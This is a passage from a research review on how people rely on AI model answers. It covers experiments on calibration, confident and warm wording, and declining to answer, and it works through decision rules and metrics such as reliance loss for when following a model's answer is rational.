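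A stated accuracy figure on its own guides users' trust less precisely. *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018) found that people trying to detect deception with a model's help trusted it more whenever its accuracy was stated, even when the figure was 50 percent, which is no better than chance. Explaining the 50 percent as a frequency removed almost all of the effect, so some participants had probably misunderstood the percentage.

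But misunderstanding can't be the whole problem. *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) used familiar analogies to explain an accuracy figure to users. The analogies could make the figure easier to understand, but that did not necessarily improve users' reliance on the system. A user who knows that a system is 75 percent accurate knows how often to expect an error, but she still has to work out which answers are wrong.

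### Spotting the wrong answers

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people four two-option questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants learned that a language model, GPT-3.5, was right most of the time but not always. The researchers had put the questions directly to the model beforehand, and it had answered exactly three of each person's four correctly.

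Participants were right 55 percent of the time before talking to the model and 71 percent afterwards. They moved towards its answer more when that answer was right. The average shift would have raised a participant's confidence in the model's answer from 50 percent to about 82 percent if it was right and 69 percent if it was wrong. Even so, participants would have scored higher, at 75 percent, if they had simply copied the model's answers.

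Participants correctly answered 72 of the 192 questions that the model got wrong, or about 38 percent. Their overall score implies that they failed to adopt about 18 percent of the model's right answers. The model gave three times as many right answers as wrong ones, so participants lost more on the questions it got right than they gained on those it got wrong, which explains the shortfall.

Participants' judgment also contributed little to some of the 72 successes. In 20 of them, the model switched to supporting the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, participants drew contradictions out of the model or pieced together the right answer from several replies. Everyone in the study had heard that the model was usually right, so the study can't measure how much that information affected them.

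In a second study, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each one, they saw GPT-4's answer, which was again right 75 percent of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Their final accuracy was 73 to 74 percent. Their confidence in the model's answer rose during the research even when the answer was wrong, though less than when it was right. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes.

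Their explanation is plausible, but honest research can also support a wrong answer if the sources are hard to interpret. Ten other people did the research without seeing any AI answer and averaged 73 percent. Two of them scored 90 and 88 percent, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen the model's answers. Careful research could therefore find most of the right answers, but ten people are too few to show that seeing the model's answers lowered the others' scores.

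Participants in a November 2026 experiment, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, had about as much trouble telling right answers from wrong ones. The AI was also right 75 percent of the time, and people followed about 72 percent of its right advice and 61 percent of its wrong advice. At those rates, they would have gotten roughly 64 percent of the answers right, 11 points below the AI. Presenting the advice in different ways, such as with explanations in ordinary language, changed how often people followed it but didn't help them tell good advice from bad.

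The gap between how often people followed right and wrong advice was 11 points there, 13 in Shaw and Nave's first experiment, which used reasoning puzzles, and about 20 in the first study by Recchia and colleagues. The tasks and models differ too much for an average to be meaningful, but in each case people followed well over half of the wrong answers.

One reason is that a model's text omits much of the available information about the model's uncertainty. A language model assigns a probability to the answer it picks, but users normally don't see it. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared those probabilities with the judgments of 301 people, who read a model's answer with its explanation and estimated the chance that the answer was right. Most had no expertise in the subjects, so they had to rely mainly on the explanation.

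Steyvers and colleagues found that readers thought language models were more accurate than they were. The models' internal probabilities, which readers didn't see, were closer to the models' actual accuracy, a difference the researchers call the calibration gap. These probabilities also separated right answers from wrong ones better than readers' estimates did, which the researchers call the discrimination gap. Longer explanations were no more accurate than shorter ones, but they made readers more confident.

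The way the researchers chose the questions may partly explain the calibration gap. They spread the questions roughly evenly over levels of model confidence, so the models answered only 50 to 63 percent correctly. Someone who expected a model to do as well as it usually does would have overestimated its accuracy on these questions. The discrimination gap is harder to explain this way, because it concerns which answers readers believed more, whatever their overall level of trust.

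### Knowing which subjects a model is good at

Users can't test a chatbot on everything, so they have to guess from the answers they have seen how it will do on other questions. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 such guesses. Participants first estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks, including law, mathematics and logic puzzles.

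For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't revise their estimates. When they did, they mostly followed a sensible idea of which skills go together. A statistical model trained on the guesses predicted that an error in chemistry would probably change people's minds about a question on metabolism, but that a right answer about a television sitcom would not affect their view of the language model's arithmetic. Errors also had more influence than successes, with a predicted 46 percent chance of changing an estimate, compared with 32 percent. An error on an easy question made people doubt the language model on hard ones, while a right answer to an easy question did little to reassure them.

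These inferences would work well for a person, since someone who can solve an economics problem can usually add. But language models don't always have the same combinations of skills as people. Llama-2, an open model from 2023, worked out an economic quantity correctly and then failed at basic arithmetic. It also answered a question about Hume's moral philosophy and then failed to say which of two simple scenarios was clearly wrong. These examples are dated, since models have improved enormously, but the problem arises for any model whose skills don't go together the way a person's do.

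It can even make a better model less useful. Vafa and colleagues express the accuracy a user actually gets as

accuracy in use = Σ h(x | f) · t(x, f(x))

where h(x | f) is the share of her questions to model f that are question x, and t is 1 if the model answers x correctly and 0 if it doesn't. A benchmark fixes the mix of questions in advance. A user chooses it herself, according to what she thinks the model can do.

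Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is normally easier. The second model is at least as good on every question. But a user who correctly sees that the first model is only good for arithmetic will ask it nothing else and always get right answers. If she concludes that the second is good at mathematics in general and divides her questions equally among the three topics, a third of its answers will be wrong.

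Vafa and colleagues then scored eight models by how well people's expectations matched their performance. GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569 on a scale from 0 to 1, for users who rely on a model when they think it is at least 50 percent likely to be right, but lowest for users who require 99 percent. They take this to mean that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes are serious. The evidence for that is weak, because all eight scores at the 99 percent threshold were between 0.379 and 0.392, and they depend on the statistical model's predictions of what people would believe.

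*Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) gives a similar picture of how people generalise. It reviews evidence that people tend to decide that a language model either can or can't do something, with little in between. Early experience of a system's weaknesses can also lead them to underestimate it later. Someone who saw a chatbot fail at a task two years ago may therefore still avoid it for that task, even if newer models do it well. All of this evidence concerns what people believe and doesn't show how often they follow a chatbot's answers in its stronger and weaker subjects.

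### Earned trust and starting trust

Participants in Experiment 4 relied heavily on the chatbot before they had any evidence about its accuracy. In first conversations where its claim was equally likely to be true or false, 74 percent of those it disagreed with switched to its answer. By the fifth conversation, this figure rose to 90 percent if the chatbot had been right every time and fell to 55 percent if it had been right half the time.

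Jones and colleagues conclude that people start out trusting chatbots and lose trust when they see errors, rather than building it up. That describes Experiments 1 and 2 well, where people were unsure and reliance had little room to rise. It is less true when people were sure of their own answers, because confirmed successes can evidently earn trust too. In Experiment 3, 67 percent followed the always-right chatbot when feedback had confirmed its answers, compared with 38 percent without feedback.

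High starting trust may come from experience. Nobody told the participants in Experiment 4 that their adviser was a chatbot, but 94 percent of those who had one recognised it as an AI. Many had presumably used chatbots before and found them mostly right, so starting at 74 percent could be reasonable. But that trust would be based on chatbots in general, so people would start out trusting an unusually inaccurate one just as much.

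People's explanations of their trust are similarly general. In *An Approach to Grounding AI Model Evaluations in Human-derived Criteria* (2025), participants often assumed that an AI's wrong answers were right, and they sometimes doubted their own judgment when they disagreed with it. Their trust seemed to rest on beliefs about AI in general, such as that it doesn't get distracted and can process huge amounts of information.

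When people are unsure and get no feedback, they seem to follow a good model almost entirely because they trusted it from the start. In Experiment 2, 90 percent followed the chatbot that had always been right, and 89 percent followed the one that had always been wrong. The model's record matters much more when people get feedback. In Experiment 4, the rate of following was 35 points higher for the perfect chatbot than for the mediocre one. Everyday users probably fall in between, since they get feedback on only some answers.

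## Why do people take the answer?

People who adopt a model's answer usually expect it to be right and doubt their own, and both can be good reasons for adopting it. Confident wording, a friendly manner, the effort of checking and the comfort of having any answer may also matter, but the evidence for them is weaker because most experiments can't separate their effects from the effect of expecting the model to be right.

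Ibrahim and colleagues group the influences on reliance by whether they affect how likely the model seems to be right, how likely users think they are to be right themselves, or what users stand to gain or lose. The woman with the Colombia hunch might write "Germany" because chatbots have usually been right when she asked them about geography, or because Colombia was only a hunch. Both are reasons to believe the answer, since they bear on whether it is correct. She might also write it because finding an atlas is a nuisance, which is a reason to use the answer but not to believe it. Or she may be swayed because the chatbot sounded confident, was charming, or simply gave her something to write down, all of which could influence her just as much if it were guessing.

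| Cause | What it predicts | Is it a reason to believe the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Experience that models are usually right | People rely less once they learn that a model is inaccurate | Yes |
| Doubt about one's own answer | People rely more on hard questions and less when confident | Yes, if the doubt is justified and the model does better |
| Effort of thinking or checking | People rely less when accuracy pays or checking is easy | No |
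| Confident, fluent wording | People follow the same answer more when it sounds certain | Only if the model sounds surer when it is right |
| Friendly manner | People follow the same answer more when it sounds warm | No |
| Having any answer at all | People stop saying "I don't know" even when the source is bad | No |

### Film questions that the AI got wrong

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people in total. Everyone got the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* or Monica's vehicle in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. People typed their answers and could always decline, for instance by writing "I don't know" or leaving the box blank. The researchers chose details that people rarely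 write about online, so the language model, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always made up an answer.

In Study 1a, some participants could ask the model each question, and the rest had no AI. The tool failed on about 10 percent of requests, so Study 1b replaced it with three saved model answers per question and showed one at random to anyone who asked.

In Studies 2 to 4, about half of the participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. In Study 2, participants also rated their confidence after each question. Study 3 dropped that rating, in case it had encouraged guessing, and repeated the payment rule at every question. In Study 4, the AI's answer appeared automatically.

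| Study | Money at stake | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Right, no AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People with access to the AI almost stopped declining, whether or not they had to ask for its answer. They were also much more confident. In Study 2, average confidence on a 100-point scale rose from 29.6 without the AI to 75.9 with it when no money was at stake, and from 37.7 to 73.5 when money was.

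When nothing was at stake, participants with the AI scored between 7 and 11 percent, about what they would have scored by copying all its answers. Two of the 18 prepared answers (white for the uniform and green for a cartoon turtle) would have been correct under the researchers' answer key, so copying them all would have scored about 11 percent on average.

With money at stake, people asked for advice less often. Requests fell from 5.44 to 4.93 out of six questions in Study 2 and from 5.27 to 4.53 in Study 3. Accuracy with the AI rose in all three studies, including Study 4, where everyone saw its answer. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that the AI would weaken the effect of stakes on declining, but found no sign of that. In Study 3, stakes raised the rate of declining by 9 points without the AI and 6 points with it. People with the AI still declined far less than people without it.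 As a result, by the rates in the table, they lost about 6 cents a question in each of the three studies, compared with roughly a cent or less for people without the AI.

### Did the participants have good reasons?

Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that following AI advice is "usually *rational*". To rule out that explanation, they chose questions that the AI would get wrong. They therefore argue that sensible delegation to a reliable tool can't explain why participants declined less often.

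Their design rules out the possibility that people followed the AI because its answers were good, but people may still have had good grounds to expect good answers. Nobody told them that these questions were unusually hard for the AI, and the published procedure includes no feedback that could have shown them this. A person whose chatbot has been right about most things would reasonably expect it to know the colour of a football shirt.

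That expectation would have been roughly correct for the leading chatbots of the time. When the researchers asked GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash the same six questions, all three got Monica's vehicle wrong but often got the others right. The participants never learned which model they were using.

Under the payment rule, an answer with probability *p* of being right earns 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) cents on average, so answering beats declining whenever *p* is above one half. People with the AI and money at stake had an average confidence of 73.5. If they meant that as a percentage chance of being right, answering was usually their best choice given what they believed. People without the AI should have declined more often, since they answered 79 percent of the questions and got only about 42 percent of those right.

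Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people decide they know enough. But people would behave the same way if their threshold stayed the same and their confidence rose. The researchers do not settle on a mechanism. People may trust the AI, it may feel easier to commit to an answer once they have one, or fluent text may suppress the doubt that would otherwise make them pause. The experiments also do not show whether people would decline as rarely when the AI is usually right.

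Participants in the groups without stakes may have taken the AI's answer simply because a wrong answer cost them nothing and, if they had never seen the film, they had no answer of their own. The fall from 44 to 3 percent in Study 1b is therefore weaker evidence than the fall from 41 to 8 percent in Study 3, where guessing could cost money.

However, trust in the AI doesn't fully explain why people asked for its answer. Asking was free, and people could ignore the answer, so someone who trusted the AI and wanted to be right should have asked at least as often when accuracy paid. Instead, people asked less often. When accuracy didn't pay, some people probably asked just to finish the task quickly.

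### What people expect of the AI

A cleaner way to test whether expectations drive reliance is to keep the AI's answers the same and change what people know about its accuracy. Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues did this in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), with 545 people and transcripts of *To Tell the Truth*, a 1950s American game show in which three contestants all claim to be the same person. Participants guessed who was telling the truth in five transcripts, then saw an AI's guesses and could switch to them. The AI was right on one, two or three of the five, depending on the set of transcripts, and about half of the participants learned its score before deciding whether to switch.

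| AI's score | Switched, score unknown | Switched, score known |
|---|---|---|
| 1 out of 5 | 22% | 14% |
| 2 out of 5 | 24% | 17% |
| 3 out of 5 | 25% | 23% |

(The percentages are shares of all transcripts, including those on which the person and the AI already agreed, so reliance levels would be higher.)

When people didn't see the score, they switched about equally often whichever AI they had. They expected it to get about three out of five right. Learning that it had done exactly that made no reliable difference, but learning that it had done worse made people switch less. We would expect this if people follow an AI because they believe it is accurate.

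People who knew that the AI had got only one of five transcripts right still switched to its answer on 14 percent of transcripts, even though that score is worse than random guessing among three contestants. Many of them may have been trying to pick out the one correct answer, since 14 percent of five transcripts is only 0.7 switches per person. Their switching therefore need not reflect an influence unrelated to accuracy.

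### Doubt about one's own answer

People in the same experiment switched less when they were confident in their own guess and more when the transcript seemed difficult. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) summarises similar findings from earlier research on advice.

Self-doubt is a good reason to take advice only if it is justified, and many people doubt themselves too little. Participants who had the best game-show AI were about 60 percent confident in their own guesses, but only 37 percent of those guesses were right. Their final answers were right 46 to 48 percent of the time, compared with the 60 percent they would have reached by always copying the AI.

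University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* describes a study with a similar result. Advice improved people's performance, but less than it could have, partly because they gave too much weight to their own judgment. They also accepted that an adviser knew more than they did on average, but had trouble applying this to a particular question.

These findings seem to contradict the film experiments, where people accepted nearly everything the AI offered. The most likely explanation is that the game-show participants had read a transcript and committed to a guess, while many of the film participants had no answer of their own.

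### The effort of thinking and checking

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people with limited time and attention may default to a model's output when a task demands more than they can process. Consistent with this, people in the film experiments made fewer requests when something was at stake, and Shaw and Nave found that people rejected more wrong answers when they had a bonus and feedback.

But comparing advice with one's own view also takes effort, and people can avoid that effort by ignoring the advice. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), people made a series of personal finance decisions with an AI's help. The AI advised one group on every decision and the other on a random subset. The advice was always sound, and nobody learned whether they or the AI had been right.

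People who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance accepted less of the AI's advice as the decisions went on, even though the advice never got worse. Their acceptance fell less when the AI sometimes gave no advice, and they accepted more of the advice they did get. Among people who considered themselves less knowledgeable, sometimes withholding advice tended to reduce acceptance. Differences in how mentally demanding people found the advice statistically accounted for this contrast between the groups.

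People therefore seem to keep whichever answer they already have when reconsidering it takes effort. If they have no view of their own, that is the model's answer. But someone with a firm view may rely on the model less when she is tired or busy, because she keeps her own answer.

### Confident wording

In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) tested how much people respond to an AI that sounds sure. For each of French, German and Japanese, they recruited 45 people who also spoke English and gave them hard geography questions in both languages. Participants saw a question such as "What is the capital of Kiribati?" and only the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's...". They then chose between using the AI's response and looking the answer up later.

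People chose the AI's response about 65 percent of the time when it opened by expressing certainty, and relied on it less when it opened by expressing doubt. The rate for responses that opened with certainty was 55 percent in French, 62 percent in German, 66 percent in English and 79 percent in Japanese.

Rathi and colleagues call this over-reliance, but an answer that sounds certain can be more likely to be right. They also had three models answer exam questions using phrases of this kind. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, was slightly more accurate when it sounded certain, and about 15 percent of its certain-sounding answers were wrong. If the geography answers had been equally good, using them 65 percent of the time would hardly have been excessive. For two versions of Llama 3.1, an open model from the same year, certain wording did not predict accuracy, and 39 and 49 percent of the certain-sounding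 answers were wrong. Confident wording is therefore a reason to believe some models but not others, and users seldom know which kind they are using.

People also seem to interpret an answer's wording rather than just being swayed by it. Hedging lowered their reliance, but adding a phrase like "I'm confident" didn't raise it. They relied even more on plain answers that said nothing about certainty. The same bilingual people took less notice of hedges in Japanese than in English, which makes sense because Japanese speakers routinely hedge more.

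Participants never saw the answers, so the 65 percent measures how willing they were to use an unseen answer instead of looking it up, not how often they adopted one. We can't infer from it whether confident wording would make someone give up her own answer.

There is better evidence that other features of a text raise confidence without good reason. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made readers more confident in answers, even though the answers were no more accurate. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* refers to research in which citations increased trust even when they did little to support the answer.

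### A friendly manner

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot that answered half of them correctly. Some participants had a neutral chatbot, while the others had one that gave the same answers with emojis, an opening "Amazing question!" and a cheerful offer to explore the topic further. Everyone could also search the web, and a browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

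Participants' odds of agreeing with a wrong answer were about twice as high when the chatbot was warm. Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth specifically increases agreement with wrong answers. But the estimated effect on right answers was nearly as large (1.9 times the odds) and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. With all the answers pooled, the effect was smaller and also not statistically significant. These results suggest that warmth may raise agreement whether or not the answer is right, as one would expect if it influences people without giving them a reason to agree. But they are also consistent with warmth having little or no effect.

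Flattery may work similarly. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, it was the tactic most closely associated with changing people's minds. But the advisers weren't randomly assigned to flatter, so flattery may have been more common in conversations that were already going well.

Neither the chatbot's warmth nor the correctness of its answers had a detectable effect on whether people checked them. Checking was mostly a habit. For all six questions, 82 people opened ordinary web pages, while 63 opened none. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to open these pages. The true share of habitual checkers is probably lower, since most people who started the survey dropped out when they learned about the browser extension.

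Participants also agreed less with the chatbot on questions they thought were hard for it, even when it was right. They rated the difficulty after answering, so the ratings may not show that they were reasoning about where a model is likely to fail. Someone who had just found a web page that contradicted the chatbot might have called the question hard for that reason. People who felt familiar with a topic were more likely to agree with wrong answers. The researchers had picked common misconceptions as the wrong answers, so knowing a little about the topic may have made them sound right.

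### An experiment that could separate the causes

An experiment could tell these causes apart by varying each one independently. Participants would first answer a set of questions alone, with the option to decline, and state the chance that each answer was right. The payment rule from the film experiments would apply throughout, so participants would earn money on average by answering only when their chance of being right was above 50 percent.

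Participants would then learn how accurate the AI is on questions of this kind, say 30, 60 or 90 percent. A practice round with feedback would make the figure believable. A comparison group would not be given a figure. If expected accuracy is what matters, people with the 30 percent AI should decline about as often as people with no AI, and the comparison group should behave like people who were given a figure that matches what the group already expects.

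An experiment could independently randomize, for each question, whether the AI's answer sounds certain or hedged and whether it sounds warm or neutral. Half of the participants would be told this. They would know that the wording was random and carried no information, so if it still changed what they did, it would be influencing them in some way other than as evidence. If it affected only the participants who weren't told, they were probably treating it as evidence.

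To test whether people take an answer just because one is there, the researchers would show an answer with some questions and tell people it was drawn at random from a long list. If people stopped saying "I don't know" even then, trust in the AI couldn't be the cause. To test whether people follow the AI to save effort, the researchers would make a reliable source available after either five seconds or a minute. If effort is the reason, people should follow the AI less when the wait is short.

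The researchers would also want to know how likely each participant thought the AI's answer was to be right. But asking can change behaviour. When Bhattacharya and colleagues asked people about the AI's accuracy before showing them its guesses, the question changed how often people switched to the weakest AI. Only half of the participants should therefore get that question before they decide.

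## When is following the model the best choice?

On a question with two possible answers, a user who can't tell which of the model's answers are wrong should always follow the model if it is right more often than she is, and never follow it if it is right less often. Following it some of the time gives an accuracy between her own and the model's. To do better than always or never following it, she needs some sign of when she is the better judge, such as being unusually sure of her own answer.

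### The rule for two options

Say the model is right with probability *p* and the user with probability *h*. Assume their errors are independent, so the model is no more likely to be wrong on the questions she gets wrong. With two options, they disagree exactly when one of them is right and the other is wrong. The model is the one that is right with probability *p*(1 − *h*), and she is with probability *h*(1 − *p*). Therefore

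P(model right, given that they disagree) = *p*(1 − *h*) / [*p*(1 − *h*) + *h*(1 − *p*)]

This is more than one half when *p*(1 − *h*) > *h*(1 − *p*), which simplifies to *p* > *h*.

Suppose the woman with the Colombia hunch is right 70 percent of the time and her chatbot 90 percent. On average, 100 questions would turn out like this:

| | She is right | She is wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 63 | 27 | 90 |
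| Model wrong | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

She and the model disagree on 34 questions, and the model is right on 27 of those, or 79 percent. She gets 90 questions right if she always follows the model and 70 if she always keeps her own answer.

If she follows the model in a random 79 percent of disagreements, to match how often it is right in them, she gets only about 86 right. Each time she keeps her own answer, she swaps a 79 percent chance of being right for a 21 percent chance. The user in the table at the start of this report made the same kind of mistake and got 75 right, instead of the 80 she would have had by copying the model.

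The rule is a special case of a result in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (Nitzan and Paroush, 1982) about how a group should vote between two options. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) explains that if the voters' accuracy is known and their errors are independent, the best rule weights each vote by the logarithm of the odds that the voter is right. The model's weight is ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, and the woman's is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. With two voters, the vote with the larger weight always wins. *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) finds that the best rule in this case is exactly as accurate as the better expert alone.

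A third voter can change that. If a friend who is right 85 percent of the time agrees with the woman, their combined weight is about 2.6, which is more than the model's. When the two of them disagree with the model, they would be right about 60 percent of the time. The calculation holds only if the friend didn't get her answer from a chatbot too.

### When she is nearly sure

The woman's 70 percent is an average over questions she knows well and questions she is guessing at. Suppose she is 95 percent sure of one answer, and she is right 95 percent of the time when she feels that sure. With *h* = 0.95, the model has only a 32 percent chance of being right when it disagrees with her. She should keep her answer, although the disagreement should lower her confidence from 95 to 68 percent.

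If she can recognise these questions, she can do better than the model. Say she is 95 percent sure on 40 of the 100 questions and right only about 53 percent of the time on the other 60. On her own, she gets 38 + 32 = 70 right. If she keeps her own answers on the 40 and follows the model on the 60, she gets 38 + 54 = 92 right, two more than if she always follows the model.

But her confidence has to be justified. On the deliberately tricky questions that Jones and colleagues used, 45 percent of the answers people gave with at least 90 percent confidence were wrong. If someone is right only 55 percent of the time when she feels sure, then by the formula the model has an 88 percent chance of being right when the two disagree, so she should follow it.

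Justified confidence may not be enough either, because the calculation also assumes that the model is right 90 percent of the time on the 40 questions she is sure about. If the model made all ten of its errors on the other 60 questions, it would disagree with her only on the two of those 40 that she gets wrong. Keeping her own answers on the 40 and following the model on the rest would then give her 38 + 50 = 88 right answers, compared with 90 if she always followed the model.

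*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves a general version of this problem. The theorem covers any fixed rule that turns the probabilities stated by two or more parties into a yes-or-no answer, where each party's probabilities are accurate on average. Unless the rule essentially always defers to the same party, it does worse than the least accurate party in some situations. The one exception is deferring to someone who is completely certain, because nothing another party says could show that she is wrong. If she is only 95 percent confident, her confidence may be justified at first but no longer justified once she learns that another party disagrees.

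The theorem concerns the worst case, so a user who keeps the answers she is sure of may still usually do well. But besides the two accuracy figures, she needs to know that her errors and the model's are independent, or have a record of who was right when she and the model disagreed.

### Shared errors

The rule *p* > *h* itself holds even if the model's errors and the user's aren't independent. Questions that both get right count equally toward both accuracies, so the model's accuracy minus the user's equals the share of questions only the model gets right minus the share only she gets right. So when they disagree and she has no other information, the answer from the more accurate of the two is the better choice.

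Shared errors affect how much she could gain by choosing well between her answers and the model's. If the model's ten errors are all on questions she also gets wrong, she can never correct it, so her best possible score is 90. If she gets all ten of those questions right, she could score 100 by always choosing the correct answer. If their errors are independent, her best possible score is 97.

In practice, people and models tend to make the same errors. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) compared people's forecasts with those of OpenAI's GPT-5 models. Their errors had a correlation of 0.96 on a benchmark of forecasting questions and 0.22 on predictions of the results of 43 social science survey experiments. Prompts meant to make the models' errors less like people's lowered the correlation in only four of eight tests and made it negative in just one.

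They also prove that this matters more to someone who is unsure how good the AI is. If she knows exactly how its forecasts relate to the truth and to her own, she can benefit from any new information it provides. If she knows only that it is at least somewhat informative, she can be sure of benefiting when the AI's errors and hers are negatively correlated. When the errors are positively correlated, she can be sure only if the AI is more informative or her own forecasts are noisier.

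Agreement is also less reassuring when the person and the model share information. In the example with independent errors, the woman and the model agree on 66 questions and are right on 63 of them, or 95.5 percent. If all of the model's errors were also hers, they would agree on 80 questions and be right on 70, or 87.5 percent. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) use the term "correlation neglect" for the failure to allow for this. Their example is a doctor who adds a test result to an AI's recommendation without realising that the AI had already used it.

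Amin and colleagues measure the value of an AI's answer by how much it could improve a person's decisions beyond what they already know, minus the harm from using it badly. In their model, people who double-count evidence they share with the AI still benefit if it knows mostly different things. When its knowledge overlaps moderately with theirs, a weak AI makes their decisions worse, while a strong one improves them. When the overlap is large, either deciding alone or letting the AI decide works at least as well as using its advice.

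### More options, unequal costs and declining to answer

With more than two options, the user and the model can disagree and both be wrong. If there are four options and wrong answers are spread evenly, the woman and the model disagree on 36 questions, and the model is right on 27 of those, or 75 percent. She should still follow it if she has no further information. But she may know enough to reject its answer. Suppose she gives Colombia 60 percent, Germany 38 percent, and Peru and Chile 1 percent each, and the model answers Peru. Combining her estimates with the model's answer puts Colombia at 48 percent and Peru at 21 percent. She should therefore keep her answer, even though she was only 60 percent sure of it before seeing the model's. With two options, she should have switched at that level of confidence.

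The most probable answer isn't always the best one to act on. Suppose the woman thinks two medicines are unsafe to take together and the model says they are safe. Assume that safe and unsafe pairs are equally common, and that she and the model are each as accurate as before on both kinds. The probability that the pair is safe is then 79 percent. If taking an unsafe pair would be 20 times as bad as needlessly avoiding a safe one, she should take the medicines together only if that probability is above 20/21, or 95.2 percent. So she should avoid the pair, even though the model is probably right. If she and the model both thought the pair was safe, the probability would be 95.5 percent, just above the threshold. But if they shared the same errors and the probability was really 87.5 percent, it would be below the threshold.

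The option of not answering works in much the same way. Byun and Wilder consider a scientist deciding whether to run an experiment that costs *c* and pays 1 if it succeeds. She should run it only if the chance of success is at least *c*. In a quiz where a wrong answer loses five times what a right one earns, answering pays only when the chance of being right is above five-sixths, or 83 percent. The woman should then answer the 66 questions on which she and the model agree and decline the 34 on which they don't. Following the model on those 34 would be better than keeping her own answers, but declining would be better still. (She might also look the answer up, if checking is worth the effort.)

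### The best policy gets the worst over-reliance score

In the original example, with equal stakes and no sign of which answers are wrong, the woman's best policy is to follow the model every time. She then accepts all ten of its wrong answers, including seven on questions she would have got right alone. This gives her the worst possible score on a typical outcome-based measure of over-reliance, such as the one in *Adjust for Trust* (2025).

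| What she does when they disagree | Final accuracy | Wrong answers she follows | Right answers she rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the model | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| Follows it 79% of the time, at random | 86% | 79% | 21% |
| Never follows it | 70% | 0% | 100% |

A researcher who looked only at the third column would conclude that the least accurate user relied on the model most appropriately. Reporting both error rates helps, but readers also need to know how often the model is right to tell which policy is best. Guo and colleagues point to a contradiction in published studies. When people with an AI do worse than the AI alone, they would have done better by always following it, which suggests under-reliance. Yet researchers using outcome-based measures often attribute the same poor performance to over-reliance, because people accepted wrong recommendations.

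In Study 1 of Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments, the chatbot was faulty about half the time. Participants who had it solved about 51 percent of the puzzles, compared with 45.8 percent for people without it. So although they followed four out of five of its wrong answers, having the chatbot didn't lower their average score. The researchers chose how often it would be wrong, though, and with more faulty answers it would have lowered the average.

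The outcome-based measure is still useful when someone depends on the user to catch the model's errors. A hospital that asks a doctor to review an AI's diagnoses will want to know how many wrong ones she accepts, but that count doesn't show whether she made bad decisions given what she knew. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) adds that such measures can't separate "active rational reliance" from "passive blind compliance", since both can produce the same answers.

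### Comparing people with a rational decision-maker

Guo and colleagues instead define over-reliance as following the AI more often than a rational decision-maker would with the same information (decision-based over-reliance). This hypothetical decision-maker sees the question, the user's own answer and the AI's answer, knows how often the user and the AI are each right in each kind of case, and has to choose one of the two answers.

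The example of the woman who is 95 percent sure on 40 questions and close to guessing on 60 shows how their method works.

The *rational baseline* is the higher of the two scores from always following the model and never following it. Here it is 90, the score from always following it.

The *rational benchmark* is the best score a decision-maker can get by choosing case by case, using everything they can see. If the only useful sign is how sure the woman feels, the benchmark is 92. The decision-maker reaches this score by following the model in every disagreement on the 60 uncertain questions and in none on the other 40. That means following the model in about 28 of the 34 disagreements, so the right reliance level is 84 percent.

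The *value of combining* the two sources is the benchmark minus the baseline, here 2 points. Guo and colleagues call it the value of rational complementation. It is how much an ideal user could gain by choosing between the two answers on each question instead of always using the better source.

A real user may fall short of the benchmark because she follows the model too often or too rarely, or because she follows it on the wrong questions. To separate the two causes, Guo and colleagues calculate the best score anyone could get at her reliance level, by following the model where its advantage is greatest. The gap between the benchmark and that score is *reliance loss*. The gap between that score and her actual one is *discrimination loss*. They divide both losses by the value of combining, but the table gives them in points.

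| User | Reliance level | Score | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational decision-maker | 84% | 92.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always follows | 100% | 90.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
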